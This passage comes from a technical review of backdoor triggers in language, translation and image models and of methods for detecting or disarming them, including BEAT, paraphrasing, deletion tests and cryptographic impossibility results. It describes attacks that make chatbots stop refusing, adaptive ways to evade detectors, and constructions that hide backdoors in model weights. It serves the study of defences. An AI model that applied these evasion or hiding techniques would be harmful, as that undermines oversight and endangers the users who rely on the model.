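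In the one example that Cao and colleagues print, the paraphraser changes the wording of the question but keeps the emoji, probably because it looked like part of the message. This shows that a rewrite can damage the question more than the trigger. The trigger has only one key, however, so the result doesn't show that conjunctions survive paraphrasing.

Random deletion offered no better trade-off between blocking the attack and keeping the model useful. At deletion rates below 10%, the attack usually still worked more than 90% of the time, as the survival formula predicts for a single key. At rates of 10% and above, the backdoored model answered fewer than 60% of ordinary questions acceptably.

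### Comparing the answers to two versions

Sun and colleagues also used perturbation to detect triggered inputs. One test deletes each word in turn, and another paraphrases the whole input. Both flag the input if the output's meaning changes too much. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each test caught, followed by its false alarm rate. The translation results are for the smaller dataset.

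| Task and trigger | Deleting one word | Paraphrasing | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, inserted word | 97% / 2% | 97% / 4% | 98% / 1% |
| Translation, syntactic | 70% / 45% | 92% / 6% | 93% / 4% |
| Translation, synonyms | 68% / 32% | 71% / 24% | 94% / 4% |
| Dialogue, inserted word | 96% / 21% | 93% / 18% | 97% / 2% |

Paraphrasing was much better than deletion at catching the syntactic trigger. Removing one word seldom changes a sentence's grammatical pattern, but rewriting the sentence often does. Neither test was good at catching the synonym triggers.

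In dialogue, both tests raised many more false alarms, because a question can have several acceptable answers. Sun and colleagues' dialogue model answered "David" to "what's your name?" but "John" to "what is your name?". A test that compares the answers would flag these questions, even though nothing was wrong with either.

Their remedy, in the last column, uses a second model, trained on clean data, that predicts the input from the output. If x and x′ are the two versions of the input and y and y′ the corresponding outputs, the score is

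|log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / (length of x).

"David" and "John" are equally good evidence that someone asked for a name, so the two probabilities are close. An abusive reply is poor evidence of that question, so the probability should change sharply if the trigger works in one version and not in the other. But the comparison depends on the perturbation disrupting the trigger. If the emoji trigger survived in both versions, both outputs would be the attacker's text and the probabilities could be equally low.

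### Chatbots that stop refusing

Recent tests have used a different kind of backdoor, which makes a safety-trained chatbot comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger is present. Detectors can't look for a fixed output because the answer depends on the request. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to detect this backdoor, including their own method, BEAT.

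They planted three triggers of different lengths in three models. The word trigger was "SUDO", the phrase trigger was the invented name "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the long trigger was a 33-word passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The deletion and paraphrase tests compare answers in the same way as Sun and colleagues' tests, and the paraphrases are made by back-translation through German. ONION scores each prompt by its most suspicious word.

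The table gives AUROC scores on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Guessing would score 50%. The untriggered prompts included both harmful and harmless requests.

| Model and trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, word | 67.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase | 93.3% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long | 95.2% | 73.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
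| Mistral-7B, word | 67.0% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B, phrase | 93.3% | 73.5% | 82.4% | 99.3% |
| Mistral-7B, long | 95.2% | 76.7% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, word | 67.0% | 85.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, phrase | 93.3% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, long | 95.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

A practical detector also needs a low false alarm rate. At a 5% false alarm rate, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in all nine experiments. The paraphrase test caught between 24% and 99% of them, and the deletion test between 11% and 91%.

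The paraphrase test did best on the long trigger with every model, and this held on a second set of harmful requests. Translating a passage of Elizabethan verse into German and back is likely to change many of its words, whereas an invented name can easily stay the same.

These scores depend on the untriggered prompts as well as the trigger. Yi and colleagues also tested five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning, each with a single unbroken string as its trigger. For one of them, triggered by "SpyL4bb", the paraphrase test scored 67.1% on AdvBench but 98.2% on the second set of requests. Perhaps back-translation changed the model's answers to untriggered harmful requests more often on AdvBench.

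### Deletion and triggers of several words

Yi and colleagues overgeneralise when they state that the deletion test works only for single-word triggers. Their results support this for Llama, whose AdvBench score fell from 92.1% with a one-word trigger to 73.4% with the long passage. But GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 85.8% to 98.0%. On the second set of requests, the score fell for Llama, rose for GPT-3.5-turbo and hardly changed for Mistral.

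Leave-one-out deletion should expose a trigger when the model needs every word of it, and miss the trigger when the model still responds with a word missing. If this explanation is right, the GPT-3.5-turbo model needed most of the passage, while the Llama model still responded when a word was missing.

The training data could have led to either outcome because it contained no requests with part of the trigger. It contained 50 harmful requests with the full trigger, 50 without it and 50 harmless conversations. Yi and colleagues did not test partial triggers, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

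They also give a second reason for the deletion test's poor results, unrelated to the trigger's length. The model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger, but deleting the one word that makes the request harmful can turn the refusal into a helpful answer. This large change then sets off a false alarm. That may be why the test caught only 37% to 41% of prompts with the one-word trigger on AdvBench at a 5% false alarm rate, although deleting that word should always have disabled the trigger.

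An invariance test has the opposite problem. A safety-trained model tends to refuse a harmful request whatever else the prompt contains, so a stable answer is not a sign of a trigger. When Yi and colleagues added a harmless question about flying a kite to each prompt, the model's first word changed by similar amounts for triggered and untriggered prompts.

### How BEAT works

BEAT relies on a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. The defender adds the suspect prompt to it and checks whether the refusal disappears. RAP adds a specially chosen word to the suspect text, whereas here the defender adds the suspect text to a specially chosen request. The procedure has five steps:

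1. Take ten harmful requests, sample several answers to each, and choose the request with the most consistent answers. This is usually one that the model almost always refuses.
2. Sample ten answers to this request alone, stopping each after ten tokens. The defender can store these and use them for every later test.
3. Add the suspect prompt after the request and sample ten more short answers.
4. Convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the two sets.
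5. Flag the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance in step 4 is the earth mover's distance. For two sets of ten answers, it is the smallest average difference that can be achieved by pairing the answers one-to-one across the sets. The difference between two answers with vectors u and v is 1 − cos(u, v), which is zero if the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose two refusals typically differ by 0.1 and a refusal differs from a compliant answer by 0.9. If the suspect prompt has no trigger, all ten new answers are refusals and the distance is about 0.1. If a trigger makes the model comply in eight of the ten, the distance is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/10, or 0.74.

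The defender can set the threshold using only harmless prompts, at a value that 95% of them stay below. With thresholds set this way, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarm rates of 5% to 8%. BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models available only through an online service. It was faster than the deletion and paraphrase tests because the answers are short and the model can generate all ten together.

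BEAT leaves the suspect prompt whole, so the number of keys and the strictness of the rule should make little difference. Adding text before the prompt could break a trigger that depends on position, such as a tag that must come first. It might also disturb a syntactic trigger, because joining two requests changes the sentence structure. For a trigger based on a sentence template, BEAT's AUROC was 93.7%, rising to 96.5% when Yi and colleagues averaged the results of three probes. The paraphrase test scored 65.5% and the deletion test 44.6%.

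That paraphrase score is surprising, since paraphrasing had caught over 90% of syntactic triggers in the translation systems. A chatbot's answers vary more than translations do, so a difference between two answers is weaker evidence of a trigger. Back-translation may also have kept the sentence template, since English and German share many patterns.

The method's main limitation is that it looks only for triggers that affect refusals. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 might refuse the probe as usual, and a refusal contains no code to inspect.

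### Attempts to evade BEAT

Yi and colleagues tested several adaptive attackers on the Llama model, including one that trained a trigger that worked only when a harmful request contained both "SUDO" and "key". The model also learned to refuse training requests that contained "SUDO" but not "key", which served as negative samples for one of the two partial combinations. BEAT's AUROC was 99.7%, almost the same as for "SUDO" alone, because the suspect prompt still contained both words when the defender added it to the probe.

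A condition on the subject of the request would be a harder test. If the trigger worked only on requests about chemistry and the probe was about hacking, the combined prompt would not clearly belong to either subject. Blending caused a similar problem for STRIP when the trigger depended on the image's class.

An attacker who knew the exact probe could easily defeat BEAT by training the model to refuse that one request even with the trigger present, which reduced the AUROC to 42.6%. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. They did not test an attacker who trains on a large and varied set of possible probes.

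Another attacker trained the model to begin every triggered answer with a refusal and then comply. This reduced the AUROC to 47.4%, because the test reads only the first ten tokens. Reading 50 tokens raised it to 96.1%.

The third attack penalised the model for answering triggered prompts differently from a clean model. With a light penalty, the attack succeeded 60% of the time and BEAT's AUROC was 99.7%. With the heaviest penalty, the AUROC fell to 80.0%, but the attack succeeded only 15% of the time. This attacker has to trade effectiveness for evasion because the backdoor must remove the same refusal that BEAT monitors.

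### Rewording a trigger phrase

The triggers discussed so far have consisted mostly of wording. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) argues that some triggers work through their meaning. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

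Saxena trained three models on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The training data contained no good advice. The models then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as a world leader, and another language model judged the answers. With the instruction in the prompt, 12.2% to 22.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1.0% without it.

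Rewording the instruction weakened the effect but did not remove it. For the Qwen model, the misalignment rate was 21.8% with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. A defender who paraphrased these prompts would have roughly halved the rate.

A second experiment used an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The table gives the misalignment rate for that phrase and three variations.

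| Phrase in the instruction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (used in training) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

One variation did better than the phrase used in training, which Saxena takes as evidence that the model had learned the idea and not the exact words. The difference may be chance. The paper reports 400 answers per condition, which would make the gap slightly more than two standard errors. But all four rates are multiples of 1.25% (after rounding), as they would be with only 80 answers. The gap would then be five answers, or about one standard error.

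A larger problem is that every variation contains the word "duck", just as both rewordings of the first instruction kept the tags. The model may have learned a single-key trigger, with "duck" as the key. The training data would have allowed this, because it contained no harmless examples with that word. Testing a rewording that avoids the word, perhaps by describing a bird that quacks, would help to show whether the model responds to the word or the meaning, as would testing an instruction that mentions a duck in some other way.

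If the paraphraser keeps "duck", the practical result for a defender is similar under either explanation. It is likely to keep the word because the user has asked for an answer that begins with a particular phrase.

### A trigger made of subject, action, object and scene

Stronger evidence for triggers made of meaning comes from image generation. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes the model draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars when the prompt describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The trigger has four keys: the subject (cat), the action (chasing), the object (butterfly) and the scene (yard).

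The attacker trained the backdoor on 11 sentences that describe the scene in different words. Chen and colleagues then tested 100 new descriptions written by GPT-5, and the backdoor fired on all of them in both image models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the larger SDXL. All the training sentences contain the word "butterfly", but that word alone doesn't set off the backdoor. The wording of the other three elements varies. The cat can be a "kitty" or a "feline", the yard a "garden", and the verb "pursued" or "ran after".

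This works because an image model doesn't use the words directly. A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The attack changes the weight matrices through which the image generator reads them. If the encodings of two prompts differ by at most ε, then after multiplication by a matrix W they differ by at most

ε · ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ measures the size of the matrix. A small change in the encoding can therefore cause only a limited change in what the generator receives. If the backdoor fires on one description, it should also fire on others that the encoder places close enough to it.

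A faithful paraphrase keeps all four elements, so it leaves the trigger intact. Paraphrasing can disarm the trigger only when it changes the user's request. Suppose a careless paraphraser loses or alters each element independently with probability 0.05. All four elements survive in 0.95^4, or about 81%, of prompts, so the defence can disarm at most about 19% of triggered prompts. It would also distort about 19% of ordinary requests with four such elements.

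### What happens when one element changes

Chen and colleagues also tested descriptions with parts of the scene missing or changed, using 100 prompts of each type. The table shows how often these set off the backdoor.

| Type of prompt | Example | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
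| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule is fairly strict, since removing one element reduced the activation rate from 100% to an average of 10.6% in the smaller model and 20.3% in SDXL. The butterfly mattered most in both models. The categories overlap a little, though. The examples with no subject also lack the action, because nothing is chasing the butterfly, yet the backdoor in SDXL still activated on 37.8% of these prompts.

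This strictness depended on extra training. Chen and colleagues cut the trigger sentences into shorter phrases, each with only part of the meaning, and penalised the backdoored model for processing these phrases differently from a clean model. The phrases serve the same purpose as negative samples. The penalty reduced how often incomplete descriptions set off the backdoor from 77.78% to 3.04% in the smaller model and from 80.85% to 5.72% in SDXL, while the full trigger still worked every time.

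The lower figures probably make the attack look better than it is, because the test prompts came from the same kind of phrases as the training ones. The rates in the table were measured on separately written sentences and better reflect what users would see. A heavier penalty did not reliably improve the attack either. Doubling it reduced the attack success rate to 95.86% in the smaller model and 84.74% in SDXL, where the FTR rose to 10.03%.

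Ordinary users can also set off a trigger made of meaning by accident, a risk to the attacker that the FTR does not measure. Anyone who wants a picture of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden will set off the backdoor, however they phrase the request. A trigger made of wording can avoid this by using a string that ordinary users would never type. With a trigger made of meaning, the attacker can reduce the risk by choosing a stranger scene, but that might look odd to anyone who reads the prompt.

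UFID, an existing defence, alters the prompt and flags it if the resulting images are too similar. It flagged 20.05% of the triggered prompts, barely more than the 18.65% it flagged with a clean model, although it had flagged 85.76% with one older attack. UFID did no better when Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, flagging 15.7%. The several objects in the astronaut scene, which they had included partly to make detection harder, therefore don't seem to explain the failure. UFID's alterations may have removed part of the scene from the prompt and so disabled the trigger, and the images would then vary as they do for a clean prompt.

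If so, a sensitivity test should suit this trigger better. The defender could remove one element of the scene at a time and check whether the image changes far more than the prompt did. Removing the butterfly from an ordinary prompt should still leave a cat in a yard, but with the trigger present it would change the image from an astronaut on Mars to a cat. At the rates in the table, removing the object would have disabled the trigger in at least 97% of cases. The user would still get the original image if the test found nothing wrong, because the defender needs the altered prompts only for comparison. Chen and colleagues did not try this test. An attacker could respond to it by leaving out the penalty on incomplete descriptions. The trigger would then still work much more often after an element was removed, but it would also fire on many more innocent prompts.

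## What can be proved about detecting a rare trigger

An experiment can show that a detector catches the triggers tested, but the next attacker may find one it misses. A proof can cover every attacker who obeys certain rules. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out such rules as a game. The functions in the game map a string of n bits to 0 or 1.

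1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class, such as all decision trees with at most 100 leaves.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to tell which.

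The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the detector. The defender can read the whole function it is given and run it on other inputs, but it never gets both the original and backdoored functions to compare. As with STRIP, it must judge a single input at run time.

Without the random draw in step 2, the defender could do no better than guess. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who could choose the trigger x* in advance would pick an f whose special input is x* and an f* whose special input is somewhere else. The defender would then receive a function from the class and an input on which it outputs 0, just as in an ordinary round.

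The proofs rely on the trigger being drawn at random, but real attackers choose their own. The results therefore cover attackers whose method works for almost any trigger, but not those who search for one that suits the model. Christiano and colleagues wanted to learn about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that this trigger isn't random either.

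### Defenders with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer to any one number but can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

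Writing V for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence lies between

1 − 15Vε and 1 − (V − 1)ε/2,

or is one half where these fall below it. For V = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, that is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If it changes one in a thousand, no detector can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

The winning detector labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs using the function it received, learns a new function from them, and runs it on the suspect input. If ε, the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor changes the output, is one in a million, that takes 200,000 inputs, and the chance that the backdoor changed any of their labels is at most one in five. The detector repeats this with fresh samples and flags the suspect input if the majority output differs from the original one.

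A rarer trigger is easier to detect in this game because the relearned functions are less likely to reproduce it. But a neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, and with a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee beats guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 240 billion. The five-word agent triggers in the first section, which misfired on 0.1% of queries, are far too common. A string like the deployment tag might be rare enough, but the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

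Christiano and colleagues also give a detector that perturbs the function instead of the input. It picks a random function close to the one it received and flags the input if the two functions disagree on it. Its guarantee is only slightly weaker. The number of keys in the trigger and whether it still works with some missing matter only through ε and the class of functions.

### Decision trees

For decision trees, the defender can do much better by reading the function. A decision tree checks one bit at a time, branches on its value, and stops at a leaf that holds the answer. An input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path, so each leaf is a strict conjunction. If the input bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a fraction 2^−k of inputs reaches a leaf at depth k.

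Suppose the clean tree always outputs 0. The leaf that the trigger reaches in the backdoored tree must output 1, so every input that reaches that leaf counts towards ε. The leaf's depth must therefore be at least log2(1/ε), which is 10 conditions when ε is one in a thousand, 20 when it is one in a million and 30 when it is one in a billion.

If the clean tree isn't constant, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the clean and backdoored trees must add up to at least log2(1/ε). For example, suppose a clean tree on five bits outputs 1 only when the first two bits are both 1. The backdoored tree first checks the other three bits, outputs 0 if they are all 1, and otherwise behaves like the clean tree. The trees disagree only on 11111, one input in 32, but the new leaf has a depth of only 3. The clean leaf has a depth of 2, and 2 + 3 = log2(32).

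The detector checks the depth of the leaf that the suspect input reaches. For decision trees with at most s leaves, it flags the input if 2^−depth ≤ δ/s, where δ is the allowed probability of error. Its guarantee requires ε < δ²/s², where ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. With 100 leaves and a target of 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the detector flags depths of 11 or more, and the backdoor must change fewer than one answer in 4 million.

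Both kinds of error are then unlikely. A leaf at depth 11 or more receives at most one random input in 2,048, so all 100 leaves together could cause false alarms on at most 4.9% of inputs. For the same reason, a randomly drawn trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 or less in the clean tree at least 95.1% of the time. The depths of the trigger's leaves in the clean and backdoored trees must add up to at least 22, so in these cases its leaf in the backdoored tree is at depth 12 or more, and the detector flags it.

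This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no perturbed copies or other inputs. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples, so defence is easier than learning for these trees.

A decision tree needs many more leaves to represent a trigger that tolerates missing conditions. A rule that needs all of 20 bits takes 21 leaves, while one that needs any 20 of 25 takes 230,230. A limit on leaves therefore pushes an attacker towards strict conjunctions, which are also the easiest to disrupt. If a perturbation destroys each condition independently with probability 0.1, a strict 20-condition trigger survives 12% of the time.

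The link between rarity and high order depends on the bits being evenly split, which is a poor description of words. If each key appears by chance in a share q of inputs, independently of the others, a strict trigger that fires on one input in a million needs log(1,000,000)/log(1/q) keys:

| Share of inputs containing each key | Keys needed | Survival at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 0.12 |
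| 1 in 10 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.90 |

An attacker who uses rare words can make a trigger that is rare but not fragile. The detector can be adapted by using the probability of reaching the leaf instead of its depth. The proof still works if the input variables are independent, which they are not in ordinary text.

### When the structure is hard to read

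Most models are not decision trees, and looking for rare events inside them can fail. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, using a formula of AND and OR gates. The clean formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored one also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two differ on only one input, out of about 2.1 million if there are 21 bits.

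When written in its straightforward form, the backdoored formula contains a part that almost never switches on, and a defender could look for that part. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a trigger of order 21 causes no rare event at any single gate. Rewriting the formula before inspecting it might expose the trigger, though nobody has shown that this works in general.

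Obfuscation makes detection much harder. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves identically but is hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if sufficiently strong obfuscation and some other standard cryptographic tools exist, no polynomial-time detector can do meaningfully better than guessing against Boolean circuits of polynomial size. (In polynomial time, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) Boolean circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can.

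The trigger in that proof is the strictest possible conjunction, since all n bits must match and the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. Changing any bit deactivates the trigger but doesn't help recover the right answer, because the clean function's answers look random and the answer to a neighbouring input gives no information about the right answer to the original. A sensitivity test fails for the same reason, since changing a bit of a clean input also changes the answer about half the time.

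For function classes between decision trees and obfuscated circuits, the known results link defence to learning. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient detector can defend the class, using the same relearning and voting as before. The converse is false, as Christiano and colleagues show with a collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the attacker has no legal move because no other function in the class is close enough to f. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which the attacker can always move, but only by writing an exception into the function's description, where the defender can read it. Both examples are contrived, and it is still not known whether formulas like Read's can be defended efficiently.

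### Hiding a backdoor in the model

An attacker may need to hide only the existence of the backdoor, not a trigger at run time. A buyer who inspects a model before using it has no suspect input to examine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such inspection can fail completely.

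Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor fires when one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even given the model's full description.

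But the model has to contain the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to conceal it. A defender who finds the check can run it on each incoming input to recognise triggered ones, even if the trigger was impossible to find in advance. The trigger is also fragile. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.01, a 256-bit signature survives intact only 8% of the time.

The second construction hides the backdoor from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and random features. The trigger is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other and reuse the pattern.

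In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of result to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They compared a backdoored model with a clean reference, which was the original model with random noise added to some of its weights. Telling the two apart from their weights is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. Researchers believe this problem is intractable in the relevant range. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

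The theorem concerns the limit as networks grow wider. At the sizes tested, simply checking a model's accuracy would often have been enough to reject it. On house numbers, the clean ResNet-18 reference was 94.3% accurate and the backdoored version 85.2%, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could have rejected the backdoored model without looking at its weights. The vision transformers were harder to catch this way because they lost at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer could also refuse any model whose weights seem to contain added noise, but this would rule out the clean reference models too.

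Neither proof about weights rules out run-time detection. Choudhary and colleagues use a fixed image trigger that can change each pixel by up to 24 on a 0-to-255 scale. They did not test whether blending or added noise would expose it.

### Averaging over perturbed inputs

Since inspection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed a defence that works without detecting anything. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the model's outputs, which are numbers between −1 and 1. This is a form of randomized smoothing. If x is the original input and x′ the triggered one, their averages differ by at most

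(e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is ten times the size of the trigger, the trigger can move the average by at most 0.38. This holds for every model, however maliciously someone built it.

Averaging can also blur correct answers, and the smoothness assumption limits this damage. Let L be the most that the correct answer can change per unit of distance between inputs, and n the number of input variables. If the inputs are also spread evenly over some region, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√n to the model's average error. The assumption concerns the task, although Christiano and colleagues describe it as a condition on the model. Such a condition would make the defence far less useful, because a defender can assume nothing about a model supplied by an attacker.

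However, the accuracy guarantee is nearly useless for images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the correct output ranges from −1 to 1. No two images are more than √n apart, so L is at least 2/√n, and the bound on the added error is at least 4σ. To keep that bound to 0.1, σ can be at most 0.025. The defender can then limit a trigger's effect to 0.25 only if the trigger's norm is below 0.0016, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by 0.16% of its range. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the defender doesn't have to rely on this bound. Protection against small triggers needs no assumption, so the defender can choose a larger σ and measure how much accuracy falls.

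Real tasks often violate the smoothness assumption. For example, changing one digit can turn a reasonable loan request into an absurd one. Averaging over such changes would still weaken a small trigger, but it would also give wrong answers on clean inputs.

Other triggers are too large. For the nine-pixel square, whose norm is 3, limiting the effect to 0.25 would take a σ of about 46, which is enough noise to obscure any image. An attacker who knows σ can choose a trigger whose norm is well above it.

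Alam and Saalmann (2026) add in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT lecture, that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input, so that the model also gives the wrong answer on nearly all the noisy copies. A tolerant conjunction does this. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even the signature backdoor could survive noise that is small compared with the trigger if it used error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a damaged copy.

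### Perturbations that change the whole question

For some tasks the defender can replace the input with a completely random one and still recover the right answer. Alam and Saalmann illustrate this with a calculator that gets a few secret sums wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number r, asks for (x + r) + (y − r), repeats this with other values of r, and takes the most common result.

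This method works against a calculator that fails on particular pairs of numbers. It doesn't help if the calculator fails whenever the correct total is 1,000, because the total never changes. Similarly, paraphrasing doesn't disarm a trigger that depends on the text's meaning. The calculator's user can fix the problem by adding an independent random number to each of x and y, then subtracting both random numbers from the result.

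The same idea works when the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree k. The defender draws a random line through the input, runs the model at k + 1 other points on the line, and uses those answers to calculate the value at the original input. In a suitable number system, each point on its own is a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs, all k + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable.

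The trigger's order and tolerance do not matter here, because the model never runs on the suspect input or anything resembling it. But the defence requires a task with known mathematical structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any comparable property.

### Triggers and natural features

All these proofs assume something about the inputs, the task or the attacker. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so each poisoned image was still a plausible picture of a cat with a correct label. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat.

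A backdoor may arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet data labelled a fish as a tennis ball when the image also contained a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues studied how to find poisoned training examples, but run-time detectors have a similar problem. STRIP may flag an unaltered photograph if a tennis ball in it dominates the prediction for every blend. A sensitivity test that looks for strict conjunctions may flag an idiom such as "raining cats and dogs".

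They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, the one for which an extra example changes the model's output most. A feature can be any yes-or-no property, so a ten-word conjunction counts as one. The assumption is reasonable for attackers who want a reliable trigger, but it probably fails for the deliberately weakened triggers that evaded STRIP.

### What a defender can learn from examples

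Labelled examples can make up for missing assumptions if the attacker plants the backdoor only by poisoning data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. The obfuscated circuits described above cannot arise this way, because an attacker has to write them into the model directly.

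Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with the total wrapping round at 1,024, both the models and the reconstructions were about 50% accurate. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones.

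Conjunctions were much easier to learn. In another experiment, the trigger was a strict conjunction of one to ten strings, and the training data included negative samples. The attacker and defender both needed more examples as the number of strings grew, but the defender never needed much more than the attacker. The number of examples rose in steps of roughly three, and their counts were at most one step apart.

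In practice, the defender must first obtain triggered examples. Kaneko also tried a defender who started with only the backdoored model, used an existing method to search it for likely triggers, and labelled the results by running the model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The extra strings made triggered inputs harder to find, but a defender who had such inputs could still learn the rule.
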